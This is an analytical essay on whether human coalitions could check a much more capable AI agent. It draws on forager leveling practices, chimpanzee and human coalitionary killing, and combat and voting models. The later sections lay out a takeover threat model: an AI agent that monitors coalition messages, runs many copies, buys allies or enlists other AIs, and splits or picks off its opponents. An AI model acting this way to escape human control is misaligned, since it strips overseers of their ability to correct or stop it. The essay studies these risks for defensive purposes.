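# Whether human coalitions could level a far more capable AI agent

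## How forager bands kept would-be rulers in check

Leveling happens when a group stops one member from gaining or keeping power over the rest. Anthropologists know it best from mobile foragers, who live by hunting and gathering in small camps that move several times a year. Many of these bands had no chief who could give orders, and their members worked to keep it that way. When someone tried to dominate them, they gossiped about him, mocked him, walked away from him and, in extreme cases, killed him. An AI system much more capable than any single human would be a very different target, but judging whether people acting together could level it requires first understanding how leveling worked among humans.

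### Insulting the meat

The anthropologist Richard Lee gave the best-known example in *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969). Lee was finishing his fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, who call themselves Ju/'hoansi. To thank them, he bought the biggest ox he could find. It weighed about 1,200 pounds, enough, he reckoned, to give each of 150 guests at least four pounds of meat. Over the following days, visitor after visitor told him he had bought a bag of bones. An old man known for his fierceness warned that so little meat would start a fight. Lee half believed them and went looking for a second cow. On Christmas morning the butchers cut into the ox's breast and found about two inches of fat, and everyone but Lee burst out laughing.

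Lee learned afterwards that the !Kung treat their own hunters the same way. A man who has killed something large sits quietly by his fire until somebody asks, then says he saw nothing much, perhaps one small animal. The people who go with him to fetch the carcass complain that he has dragged them all that way for a heap of bones, and custom requires him to agree. Lee asked a hunter named Tomazo why anyone would insult a man who was about to feed their children. Tomazo said the insults guard against arrogance. He explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of everybody else as his servants, and one day his pride will make him kill somebody. Insulting him, Tomazo said, is how "we cool his heart and make him gentle."

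People deliver the insults routinely, without waiting for the hunter to boast. The custom therefore works as prevention, and it takes almost no effort.

Lee's own case also shows a limit of ridicule. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles, and he sometimes cut off people who would not cooperate with him. The !Kung resented having him at the water hole but also dreaded his leaving. Their joke hurt him because he wanted their good opinion, and he took it as a lesson about his own arrogance, but he kept his monopoly on tobacco.

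### Upstarts and the people who hold them down

An upstart is someone who tries to dominate a group whose members expect equal treatment. Tomazo's proud young hunter could become one. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argued that members of egalitarian societies keep them equal on purpose, guided by a shared dislike of bossiness. He called such a society a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the rank and file jointly dominate their leaders and any upstarts. Earlier writers had mostly explained egalitarian societies by ecology, or by social conditions that kept people equal without anyone intending it.

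In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm (1999), who had studied wild chimpanzees as well as people, argued that humans, foragers included, readily form ranks with a dominant individual at the top, as the other African apes do. On his account, people want to dominate but also hate to submit, and the second motive wins where the weaker members of a group can form a large, united coalition. The coalition then has to keep watch for as long as it wants to stay free, because new upstarts keep appearing.

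Boehm used "power" to mean the ability to intimidate others, take things from them, force them to act, or control them through authority. Good hunters and speakers have influence in a band, and people seek their advice, but they cannot compel anyone. Boehm also conceded that these bands are often more equal among men than between men and women.

Boehm's evidence included a survey of 48 societies, from small foraging bands to more settled groups. He found that they controlled leaders through public opinion, criticism and ridicule, disobedience, and extreme sanctions, up to killing. He described the ethnographic basis of his project as slim. He also recognized that when followers stay watchful and leaders know it, control becomes routine, and a visiting anthropologist may see very little of it. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a quiet camp and a camp in uproar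 can both count in its favor.

### From gossip to killing

*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) adds detail about the sanctions by collecting descriptions of four African forager groups: the Mbuti of the Ituri rainforest in Congo, the San of southern Africa (who include the !Kung), the Hadza of northern Tanzania, and the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania.

The mildest sanction is talk. San people gossip about an offender, sing songs about what he did, and criticize him directly. In a Mbuti camp, anybody may stand in the middle and harangue everyone present, and the culprit is especially mortified if the speaker points at him or names him. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner studied this kind of criticism among the Ju/'hoansi. According to Thomson and colleagues' account of her 2005 findings, older women were disproportionately likely to start it, which may have made the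 target less likely to hit back. Critics lost little by complaining or lampooning, but when somebody behaved like a big shot, one critic was generally not enough and several people had to coordinate.

Foragers ridicule a person more sharply when he shows no modesty. Colin Turnbull, an ethnographer of the Mbuti, wrote that they met any drift toward charismatic leadership with mockery, and that they exaggerated it until even the victim was laughing. A man who has joined in the laughter has less reason to hold a grudge. The !Kung use their word for "chief" mockingly. Lorna Marshall, who lived among them, described them as extremely dependent on belonging and companionship, so the group's disapproval was painful in itself.

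If a would-be leader puts up with the jokes and keeps giving orders, people disobey him. Among the Mbuti, one man carries messages between the band and neighboring villagers. The villagers may take him for a chief, but he has no authority inside the band. If he tries to use his position to gain power at home, people can ignore, replace or shun him. Disobedience works because a would-be leader has no way to enforce his orders. People in these groups can mostly find their own food and make their own tools, and they don't need a leader's permission to do so.

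Desertion goes further because it takes away the people an upstart would rule. James Woodburn, who worked with the Hadza, observed that they could move camp without losing property or sacrificing any important interest. They traditionally moved every two to five weeks, and anyone who found a campmate overbearing could join another camp. Wiessner made a similar point about the San, whose camp membership changed so often that the central figure in a camp never gained much power over its decisions.

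A band could expel an offender. In George Silberbauer's account of the San, campmates may ease out a person who shows no repentance, offends repeatedly or ignores the band's criticism. They make him feel so unwelcome and lonely that he leaves without a fight. Outright exile is rarer. In one Mbuti case, people blamed a series of deaths on a campmate's witchcraft and sent him away instead of beating or killing him.

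Killing is the most extreme sanction, and the Hadza mainly show how the threat of it works. Hadza men have ready access to bows and poisoned arrows, which are as dangerous to a strong man as to a weak one. Bloodshed is infrequent, but everyone knows it could happen, and Woodburn thought this made people wary of openly flouting the rules. How often groups carried out planned executions of domineering men is a separate question. The primatologist Richard Wrangham has argued that such killings played a large role in human evolution.

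Bands skip steps as they move up this scale. They usually escalate because the offender has ignored something milder, but groups also differ in what they try first. The Mbuti and the San rely on collective pressure. The Hadza, who by Woodburn's account had no procedure for making joint decisions, rely more on walking away and on the men being armed. Thomson and colleagues say all three groups form coalitions against domineering people, but their summary lists group ridicule and disapproval only for the Mbuti and the San.

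### What the comparisons can show

Vivid cases are easy to pick, so systematic comparisons matter more. In *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023), Garfield, Ringen and colleagues examined one ethnographic document for each of 131 largely non-industrial societies. They coded whether each document gave evidence of punishment for adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and breaches of religious or food rules. Of the four kinds of punishment they coded, physical punishment appeared in 38% of the documents, material punishment (such as fines) in 35%, execution in 34% and reputational punishment (such as gossip) in 25%.

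They then fitted a statistical model that controlled for shared cultural ancestry and the length of each document. They estimated that, other things equal, the odds of finding reputational punishment in a stratified society were about a fifth of the odds in an egalitarian one (a log-odds coefficient of −1.55), with a 96% probability that the association runs in that direction. They had predicted the opposite, because they reasoned that a bad reputation does more harm in a hierarchy. For execution, the estimated odds were a little over three times as high in stratified societies, with an 87% probability for the direction.

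These figures partly support Boehm's theory. Gossip and ridicule seem to be characteristic tools of people without rulers. But execution seems to be at least as much a tool of rulers, and little in these figures suggests that bands of equals killed more readily than kingdoms did. However, there was somewhat more evidence of execution in societies that did not store food, which include many mobile foragers.

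None of the five offenses is domination, so the data would record the execution of a bully only if the bully had also broken one of the coded rules. Garfield and colleagues did not separate punishment by officials from punishment by neighbors, and they suspect that ethnographers miss a good deal of gossip because people gossip in private. The 34% is therefore not the share of societies that killed their upstarts, which nobody counted.

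Thomson and colleagues come closer to the question, with a much narrower sample. They searched a large database of ethnographies for passages on leadership, status, wealth and social control, and found 666 paragraphs on the four African groups in 73 documents, mostly from fieldwork between 1950 and 1985. After they dropped the paragraphs that mentioned none of their themes, 543 remained. A second coder checked a tenth of the material and agreed with the first 81.4% of the time. Six practices kept recurring:

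- moving camp
- open access to resources and roles
- sharing
- leadership without coercion
- decisions by consensus, or by each person alone
- the enforcement of norms through ritual, ridicule and other sanctions

The Okiek move less than the Hadza, San and Mbuti, and their lineages inherit rights to the products of particular tracts of land. Only about 5% of the ethnographic paragraphs on the Okiek mentioned mobility as a leveling practice, compared with 48% for the Hadza, 30% for the San and 24% for the Mbuti. The Okiek also used fewer of the leveling practices overall. These percentages are rough because they measure what ethnographers wrote about, and the Hadza and Okiek figures rest on 33 and 43 paragraphs.

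Leveling can also weaken when a single people changes its way of life. Some !Kung who settled down developed centralized leadership and differences in wealth. After the Lanoh, forager-traders in Malaysia, resettled in larger communities in the late 20th century, competition for leadership grew and elders began to assert more influence over younger people. Leveling seems to weaken when people can no longer leave or when they need the upstart's property.

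It is much less certain how common leveling was among foragers in general. Thomson and colleagues chose these four groups partly because the groups were already famous for equality. An earlier trial search across foragers worldwide returned more descriptions of hierarchy than of egalitarianism, though the search terms may have caused that. Boehm believed that humans basically lived as political equals until about twelve thousand years ago. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki, among others, have argued that anthropologists underestimate how many early societies were settled and stratified. Leveling can serve as a model whichever side is right, because some groups did it and observers recorded how.

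### Equality without a love of equality

The main recent criticism of the egalitarian picture concerns motives. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) reviewed traditional societies that anthropologists have called egalitarian and found that they are often unequal in seven respects: embodied capital (such as strength and skill), social ties, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, material wealth and land, and reproduction. They also collected evidence that people in these societies do not reliably prefer equal outcomes. They propose to define an egalitarian society as one where most people can secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy. On their account, rough equality results because each person resists sinking below the others, and nobody has to value equality for its own sake.

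An experiment with the Hadza supports this reading. In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) asked 117 participants to privately divide food between themselves and another member of their camp. Participants sometimes began with more than the other person and sometimes with less, and unlike in earlier giving experiments, they could take as well as give. Among those who began with more, 40.9% gave some away and 30% took even more. According to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), 58.8% of those who began with less took from the other person, often more than they needed to draw level. The most common single choice was to take everything.

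The overall division still came out roughly equal in one condition, when participants began with less and could take, but not when they began with more and equality depended on their generosity. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, one of the researchers, compares this with camp life, where neighbors soon demand a share from a person with a large pile of food. Anthropologists call this demand sharing. It requires only that neighbors are free to ask and that the owner finds it hard to refuse, so the owner need not be generous.

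Because people made their decisions in private, the researchers could measure their own preferences, but there were no onlookers to complain as they normally would. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a Hadza camp divides a carcass in front of everyone, and they concern food, whereas Boehm's theory is about power. But they do make it hard to maintain that forager equality rests on an unusual private taste for fairness. Smith and colleagues allow for norms of fairness that other people enforce, which is close to what Boehm described.

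In *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) reviewed laboratory games and field evidence and concluded that people often punish to bring a rival down to their own level or below it, whether or not the rival then behaves better. They also noted that punishment often provokes retaliation, and that outside the laboratory people can withhold help or keep their distance instead. This fits the forager record fairly well, since foragers commonly use sanctions that demand little of the punisher and rarely use more demanding ones.

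Most of Boehm's account survives. He assumed that people would dominate others if they could, and both the sanctions and the basic arrangement, in which many weaker people hold down a stronger one, are well documented. The shared ethos looks weaker as an explanation. Boehm thought that egalitarian society could not have arisen without a moral community that agreed on what was wrong and acted on that judgment. If self-interest matters more, the agreement may last only as long as each member expects to lose by the upstart's rise. A person who gets more from a powerful patron than from his equals has a reason to stay out of the coalition, and the !Kung who dreaded losing Lee's tobacco were perhaps close to that position.

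### Carrying the model over to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools, such as those for searching files, running programs or sending messages. It runs on a trained model, which is made up of stored numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can run from the same weights at once. People in a forager camp always knew who the upstart was and where he slept, but a coalition acting against an AI agent might have as its target one copy, all of the copies, or the weights.

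The capability gap is how much better the target is than any one member of the coalition at the skills that decide the contest. A !Kung hunter might be far better than his neighbors at killing antelope, but that skill gave him little protection when they laughed at him, left him or attacked him with their own arrows. An AI agent might be far better than people at the skills that would decide a contest with them, such as persuasion, planning or breaking into computer systems.

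The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has already applied Boehm's idea to AI, but testing it there requires a definition of success. Leveling an AI agent would mean ending its power over people, whether or not they destroy it. In Boehm's terms, the agent could no longer intimidate them, take things from them, force them to act or control them through its authority. It might keep running and even do useful work, much as a hunter whose meat everyone had insulted stayed in camp and kept hunting. Deleting one copy would not count as leveling if other copies kept the same power over people.

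## Why weaker people could remove a stronger one

The best fighter in a forager camp could probably beat any one of his neighbors, yet together they could get rid of him if he became a tyrant. Numbers alone can't explain this, because in most primate species that live in groups with several adult males, one male holds the top rank by winning fights, even though the animals he dominates outnumber him just as heavily. Humans must have had some further advantage. Researchers disagree about what it was, and humans might lose several of the proposed advantages against an AI agent.

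### When chimpanzees gang up

Chimpanzees also gang up on members of their own group and sometimes kill them. Boehm thought they single out bullies, much as humans do. Wrangham (2021) reexamined the cases Boehm had collected and disagreed, in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*.

Boehm found 13 severe attacks on adult male chimpanzees. In seven, the victim died at once or within days. In the other six, he survived with a lower rank, sometimes after a long period alone. For three of the attacks, observers saw only the aftermath, and one of those victims may not have been killed by chimpanzees.

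The alpha is a group's top-ranking male, and he bullies the others more than anyone else does. If gangs formed to stop bullies, alphas should have been the usual victims. Wrangham counted alphas as attackers six times and as victims three times. (Where he goes through the attacks by name, he has the alpha winning seven.)

These counts are too small to be strong evidence. If an alpha were equally likely to be attacker or victim, he would still be the attacker in at least six of nine cases about a quarter of the time. Each group also has only one alpha and several other males, so three alpha victims may be more than chance would produce. The better evidence is that whenever an alpha lost, the male who had led the attack took his place, so the rest of the group still lived under an alpha.

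The death of Pimu, an alpha chimpanzee at Mahale in Tanzania, is the best example. Pimu was grooming with a rival, Primus, when he bit Primus on the hand for no obvious reason. Primus bit him in the face, and the two fought while two other males tried to separate them. Nine minutes after the fight began, Primus had gone and Pimu was wounded. Four males led by Alofu then arrived and immediately attacked Pimu. Alofu had apparently heard the fight and come to take advantage of it. The attack continued on and off for more than two hours, although two males made some effort to defend Pimu. He died, and Alofu became alpha.

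Alofu's allies behaved like most followers in these attacks, who tend to back whichever male is winning. This is safe for a chimpanzee who can't know what the others intend, but it doesn't restrain the winner.

Chimpanzees are much more efficient when they raid a neighboring group than when they attack a member of their own. Raiders move quietly, stop to listen, stalk a victim and attack as soon as they reach him. They usually finish within 10 to 20 minutes. Nine of ten lethal raids on adult males involved at least six attackers, while two of the seven fatal attacks inside a group involved only two. In four of the five within-group attacks that observers saw from the beginning, the victim had walked up to his attackers.

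Wrangham's explanation for the difference is that raiders have nothing to discuss, because they are all on the same side and any stranger will do as a victim. Inside a group, the attackers would first have to agree on a victim and find out who would join them, and chimpanzees cannot do either.

Some researchers read the ape evidence less strictly. Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019), in *Zoon politikon*, described coalitions in which lower-ranking male primates stop the top males from taking too large a share, without changing anyone's rank. Female chimpanzees in captivity sometimes act together against a bullying alpha, and female bonobos routinely join forces to defeat aggressive males. Apes can therefore restrain a stronger individual without language, at least when enough allies are nearby, but they apparently can't agree to remove him days in advance.

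### How people plan a killing

Wrangham uses the term targeted conspiratorial killing for a killing within the group that people plan in advance so that they face little risk themselves. Someone who wants a tyrant dead must first tell another person, out of the tyrant's hearing, and learn whether that person feels the same. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, lists what such a plan requires: naming a particular individual, justifying the wish to kill him, sounding out a partner, and arranging to meet at a set time and place. All of these depend on sophisticated language.

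The first conversation in a plot to kill someone is presumably the riskiest, because the listener may be loyal to the target. Gossip makes it safer, because people who have complained about a man for months already know roughly who else is fed up with him, and they can sound out others with another complaint before anyone mentions killing.

The group then has to agree that this man should die. Agreement makes the killing easier and also protects the killer. A man who kills a campmate without it may look like a danger to everyone, and the others may kill him next.

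The group usually chooses one executioner in advance, typically a male relative of the victim. Gintis and colleagues describe groups doing the same after warnings and ostracism have failed. A relative can probably get close without arousing suspicion, and the family may be less likely to seek revenge if one of its own took part in the killing.

The executioner then kills by ambush, when the victim has practically no chance to fight back. Sometimes the whole group attacks together instead, or one man kills on his own responsibility and the community approves afterwards. A man who acts alone risks having misjudged his neighbors' feelings.

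Biologists distinguish reactive aggression, an impulsive response to a threat or provocation, from proactive aggression, which is premeditated. A powerful man with a quick temper does well in a fight that starts in front of him, but his strength helps him very little in an ambush, where someone he has no reason to fear has chosen the time and place. Pimu's attackers needed two hours, and observers reported injuries to the attackers in three of the 13 chimpanzee cases, but people who plan well can avoid nearly all of that danger.

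Secrecy also keeps the victim from gathering allies. Wrangham's argument depends heavily on this, because he assumes that weaker members always gain by killing a selfish alpha if they can do it at little risk and before he can form a coalition of his own. He adds that killing a bully may be less risky than punishing him more mildly, since a survivor can take revenge later. This reasoning holds only if death ends the threat, as it does with a human.

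### Weapons as an equalizer

Other researchers credit weapons. Woodburn, an ethnographer of the Hadza, wrote in 1982 that where men carry lethal hunting weapons, "effective protection against ambush is impossible." Even a weak or cowardly man could secretly kill anyone he saw as a threat. Paul Bingham emphasizes that humans are far better than other primates at clubbing and throwing, and argues that this made it much easier for a group to punish one of its members.

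Gintis and colleagues built a broader theory on the same idea. They argue that lethal weapons, together with people's strong dependence on one another, ended the primate hierarchy in which physical prowess decided who ruled. A chimpanzee who wakes to find rivals attacking him can fight back, and three or four males may batter him for twenty minutes without killing him, but a spear can kill a man before he wakes. They say the theory would be in serious doubt if anyone found a primate society with several males and females that kept its members equal without weapons. They don't think bonobos qualify, because bonobos still have dominance hierarchies.

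Wrangham objects that the dates of new weapons don't fit. He believes that killings of domineering men made humans tamer over many generations, and the earliest fossils with signs of this change, such as shorter faces and smaller teeth, are about 315,000 years old. If weapons started the process, a new and deadlier kind should have appeared shortly before then. But people already had sophisticated spears by 400,000 years ago, he argues, and the earliest known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old.

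This objection is now somewhat weaker. Wrangham's evidence for early spears came from Schöningen in Germany, where archaeologists had found wooden spears among the remains of butchered horses. *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior* (Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues, 2025) dates the spears to about 200,000 years ago, based on how far proteins had broken down in fossils from the same layer. *Terminal ballistic analysis of impact fractures reveals the use of spearthrower* (2023) gives an older age, around 400,000 years, for the wooden spear remains from Clacton-on-Sea in England. But the best evidence for well-balanced throwing spears now comes from after the period when Wrangham thinks humans began to change. Wood rarely survives that long, so earlier ones may have rotted away.

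The new date also supports Wrangham's objection that weapons can't explain why only our species became tamer, because other human species had them too. Hutson and colleagues attribute the Schöningen spears to Neanderthals, whose skeletons show no sign of this change. Wrangham's remaining objection, that weapons aren't needed for killing, doesn't depend on dates. Lions, wolves and chimpanzees can kill their own kind without them, and people have executed one another by drowning, beating or throwing the victim off a cliff.

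The dating of language is also a problem. Gintis and colleagues cite work that puts its origin more than 700,000 years ago. If that is right, language is as old as the spears and, like them, was not exclusive to our species. Wrangham's argument requires our ancestors to have had more sophisticated language than Neanderthals. He calls this plausible but hotly debated, and acknowledges that apparently nobody has explained why it would have happened.

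Archaeologists may eventually settle whether weapons or secret planning came first. The order matters much less for a coalition facing an AI agent, because an ambush requires both a plan the target doesn't know about and an effective way to hurt the target. Wrangham himself accepts that weapons make killing easier, but a group with spears and no secrecy would face a target who was ready for it.

### What the upstart needed from the others

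Dependence, the other factor Gintis and colleagues identify, explains why a strong man would care about his neighbors even before anyone threatened to kill him. When even the best hunter is injured or ill, he eats only if other people share. Hunting large game is also more worthwhile when the hunter can exchange meat for a share of future kills. An upstart who drove everyone away would have lost the people he relied on for food when he couldn't hunt.

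Gintis and colleagues argue that this changed once people could accumulate material goods, because someone who wanted to dominate could use them to control allies and to block attempts to disable or kill him. Dominance is then worthwhile as long as it brings in more than the ruler spends on building a coalition and hiring guards. Mobile foragers, who had little more than a bow and a few days' food, had very little to pay guards with.

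Gintis and colleagues treat wealth as necessary but not sufficient for the return of strong rulers. Farming and private land led to great political inequality in only a few societies, and states with a monopoly on force appeared only after a millennium of settled agriculture. Wealth makes an upstart harder to remove because he needs his neighbors less and can pay some of them to guard him from the rest.

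### How much of this anyone knows

Wrangham acknowledges weaknesses in his theory. Nobody knows how often people executed one another in the Pleistocene, which ended nearly twelve thousand years ago, or what kinds of people they killed. The anatomical changes he relies on are indirect evidence and might have other causes. The record from living peoples is also thin, because capital punishment has tended to disappear very rapidly among them.

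Wrangham also concedes that theorists haven't worked out when weaker members would gain by killing an alpha. A strong leader who contributes a lot to shared projects might be worth keeping, even if he takes more than his share. Wrangham sets this possibility aside by assuming that the alpha is selfish and can be killed at little risk. It is harder to tell whether weaker members would gain by removing a tyrant who is useful, as a powerful AI agent might well be.

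Some of Wrangham's critics think that killing was unnecessary. Del Savio and Mameli, for instance, propose that groups with good language could control domineering members by ostracizing them. Wrangham replies that a strong male could simply take what the others refused to give him, and that to his knowledge nobody has shown that ostracism works without the threat of execution. That is a fair challenge, but nobody has shown that ostracism fails without that threat either.

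These gaps weaken the evolutionary theory more than the use of leveling as a model. The theory that executions reshaped human nature depends on how many there were over hundreds of thousands of years, but showing that weaker people can remove a stronger one only requires evidence that they have done it. Wrangham reports that capital punishment has been recorded among mobile foragers on every continent, and that aggressive bullies were a common type of victim.

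### Hobbes and Hume on rough equality

Thomas Hobbes drew a political conclusion from this vulnerability in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people are roughly equal by nature because the weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest, either by secret machination or by confederacy," and concluded that without a government nobody is strong enough to be safe. The killings that Wrangham describes combine both methods, since the confederates plan in secret.

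Hobbes also thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, because prudence comes from experience, and equal time gives everyone equal experience of the things they apply themselves to. His argument depends on something like this being true. Secret plotting works against a strong man who is about as clever as his neighbors, but it would work much less well against someone who could reliably guess their plans, as a far more capable AI agent might.

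In section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us, or make us feel their resentment however badly we provoked them. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and they could hold no property against us. He wouldn't call this arrangement a society, because society presupposes a degree of equality.

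Hume imagined humans as the stronger party, living among creatures too weak to make their resentment felt. With a sufficiently capable AI agent, humans could be the weaker creatures, subject to whatever treatment the agent chose. Foragers never faced an upstart like that, because even the weakest man in a Hadza camp could make his resentment felt with one arrow.

But Hume thought a weaker side could sometimes overcome superior force by dividing the stronger one. He wrote that men, when united, are strong enough everywhere to keep women in subjection, but that women can commonly break up this confederacy through charm and persuasion. A persuasive AI agent could divide a human coalition in the same way, whether or not it was the weaker party.

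### Five conditions to test on an AI agent

Language, weapons and dependence are competing explanations of human evolution, but all three can help explain why a group could remove an upstart. Together they give five conditions. A group can sometimes succeed without meeting all five, such as by overpowering a target who knows exactly what is coming, but each unmet condition makes leveling harder.

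1. The target cannot overhear the group or out-plan it. An AI agent might have access to the messages people use to organize, and might work out their plan before they had finished agreeing on it.
2. The target is vulnerable to means that ordinary members of the group possess. An AI agent has no body to ambush, and most people have no access to the hardware it runs on.
3. The target has one body, so a single successful attack ends its power. An AI agent might have many copies running in different places.
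4. The target needs the group. An AI agent may need people to supply electricity and maintain machines, but it doesn't need their company, and it could come to need their labor less.
5. The target cannot quickly raise a counter-coalition. An AI agent could make offers to a great many people at the same time, and it might also find allies among other AI agents.

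## How many weaker agents can outweigh one stronger agent

None of these five conditions sets how many people a coalition needs. Two or three men with spears could ambush the best fighter in a camp, who was only somewhat stronger than they were. An AI agent might be a hundred or a thousand times better than any one person at whatever decides the contest. Whether a larger coalition could make up for that gap depends on how its members' efforts combine.

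### A formula for unequal contests

Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, gives each animal a number for its fighting strength. An animal of strength f beats one of strength g with probability f/(f + g), so an animal three times as strong as its opponent wins three out of four fights.

When two animals fight as a coalition, Ihara adds their strengths and multiplies the total by a synergy factor, s. An s above 1 means the allies achieve more together than their separate strengths would suggest, perhaps because they communicate well or divide up the work, while an s below 1 means they get in each other's way. With an s of 0.4, two equally strong animals are weaker together than either would be alone.

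Ihara modeled contests among only three animals, but the same rule extends easily to a crowd. (The extension and the figures that follow from it are not Ihara's.) Suppose that n people, each of strength 1, face an agent of strength x. They win with probability sn/(sn + x). For an agent 100 times as strong as any one person, so that x = 100, their chances of winning are:

| People | s = 1 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
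|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A thousand people who coordinate perfectly would beat the stronger agent about 91% of the time. If poor coordination wastes nine tenths of their strength, they would win only half the time. Hendrycks has proposed that no agent should be stronger than all the others combined, but even that limit would not be enough if the others coordinated badly.

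Under the formula, a coalition needs x/s people for an even chance of winning, nine times as many to win 90% of the time, and 99 times as many to win 99% of the time. The higher odds matter because a coalition may have to win more than once, as forager bands did whenever a new upstart appeared. A coalition with a 91% chance in each of ten contests would win all ten only about 39% of the time, if the results were independent.

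A larger coalition is also likely to have a lower s, because more people have to agree on a plan and carry it out together. If s falls as fast as n rises, extra members don't improve the coalition's chance, which stays at 50% along the diagonal of the table, from 100 people to 1,000 to 10,000.

### When extra members get in the way

Fights between groups of animals provide some evidence on how much numbers matter. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of these fights. In 25, larger groups won more often than chance would predict. Seven detected no effect of group size, and in one, on vervet monkeys, the smaller group won more often.

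They then looked at wild vervets in South Africa to find out why. Larger groups were more spread out, and a group was more likely to win when it was less spread out than its rival. Their explanation is that a big group can't fit around one fruiting tree, so its members feed in several places and some are too far away to join a fight easily. In their mathematical model, this spread can cancel the advantage of numbers, although larger groups still win under most conditions.

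Experience can matter as well as group size. In *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, Green, Thompson and Cant (2022) analyzed 19 years of fights between groups of wild banded mongooses. The number of males and the age of the oldest male were the two strongest influences on which group won.

These studies support the idea that numbers usually help, but they can't give us a value of s for humans. The review by Gareta García and colleagues counts each study as a yes or no, so it doesn't measure how much one more fighter helps. The animals were fighting their own kind, and no group faced an opponent a hundred times as strong as each of its members. People can coordinate by phone from opposite sides of the world, so they don't have the vervets' difficulty. But they still have to agree on what to do, and they may depend on networks that a capable AI agent could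 disrupt.

### Ganging up or waiting in line

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of combat, now known as Lanchester's laws. Johnson and MacKay (2015) applied them to human evolution in *Fight the power*.

The linear law describes a fight along a line, where only equal numbers from each side can fight at once and the rest wait behind them. A side's strength is then the ability of each fighter multiplied by the number of fighters.

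The square law describes a fight in which everyone can attack at the same time. Suppose n people, each of ability a, fight m opponents, each of ability b. The opponents suffer losses at a rate of a × n, and the people suffer losses at a rate of b × m. Dividing one rate by the other and adding up the losses over the whole fight shows that the people win if a × n² is greater than b × m². Group size is squared because the larger side makes more attacks and also divides the enemy's attacks among more targets.

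Under the linear law, it would take 100 ordinary people to match a single fighter who is 100 times as effective as each of them, but under the square law it would take only ten, since ten squared is 100.

Johnson and MacKay illustrate the linear law with an 1867 battle in Wyoming. Crazy Horse led about a thousand Sioux warriors against 26 American soldiers and a few armed civilians, who had taken cover inside a ring of wagons. When the warriors attacked on foot up a narrow ravine, the men in front kept those behind from shooting, and the attackers eventually withdrew. The year before, two thousand Sioux had surrounded 81 cavalrymen and killed them all. Besides the ravine, the soldiers at the wagons had the advantage of new breech-loading rifles and several thousand rounds of ammunition.

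Under the square law, the weaker side also fares much better if it stays together. In an example from Johnson and MacKay, 100 fighters face another 100 of equal ability who arrive in two halves. The first force defeats each half in turn and has 71 survivors. Similarly, ten people attacking together would be an even match for the fighter who is 100 times as effective, but it would take 100 people to wear that fighter down if they fought one at a time. This assumes that injuries gradually use up the fighter's strength and that there is no recovery between fights. An AI agent would get the same benefit if it dealt with the members of a coalition separately, before they could act together.

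Unfortunately for large coalitions, conditions that fit the square law seem uncommon. Johnson and MacKay say that evidence for it from real battles is scant and that outcomes are usually closer to the linear law. The outnumbered side can generally limit how many enemies reach it. Even in an unarmed fight, only three or four attackers can reach one victim at once. They think the square law fits small surprise raids much better, because a lone victim has nobody to stand back-to-back with.

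An experiment with ants supports the idea that terrain matters. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) simulated battles between strong and weak fighters on a computer. They then put a fixed number of Australian meat ants, the stronger fighters, into arenas with increasing numbers of weaker Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died in complex arenas than in simple ones. In CSIRO's *Ant wars*, Samuel Lymbery explains that large armies have trouble surrounding their opponents in tunnels, alleyways or difficult terrain.

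Stopping an AI agent could easily resemble a fight in a tunnel, where only a few people can take part at once. A million people might want to shut down a data center, but only a few would have the keys, passwords or knowledge to do it safely. The others could contribute support, money and perhaps replacements for those few. The agent could also increase its own numbers by running more copies of itself, which would help it disproportionately under the square law.

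### Whether thinking adds up

Lanchester's laws concern force, but much of a contest with an AI agent would be about planning. A second person helps push a car but may not help find a good chess move, because both people may come up with the same bad one.

Chess offers a good way to measure gaps in ability. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system that predicts a player's average score, counting a draw as half a win. In its most common form, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. This is Ihara's rule in different units. If a player with rating R has strength 10^(R/400), then a player of strength f has an expected score of f/(f + g) against a player of strength g. A player 100 times as strong as another is 800 points ahead, and one 1,000 times as strong is 1,200 points ahead.

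If chess strength added up like force, every doubling of a team would add about 120 rating points. A team of 143,000 beginners rated 1,000 would then play at about 3,060, higher than any human has ever been rated. This is hard to believe, because beginners tend to overlook the same things, and they can't find a trap ten moves ahead by voting if none of them can see it.

Voting helps when voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. Suppose 1,001 people must choose between two moves, and each has a 55% chance of choosing the better one. The majority will then be right more than 99.9% of the time. If that chance falls to 45%, the majority will be right less than 0.1% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in the 18th century. A more capable opponent can exploit it by steering the game into positions where the natural-looking move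 is wrong.

### World champions against the crowd

Several world champions have played a single game against a crowd, and the two best-known games show what a crowd needs to compete.

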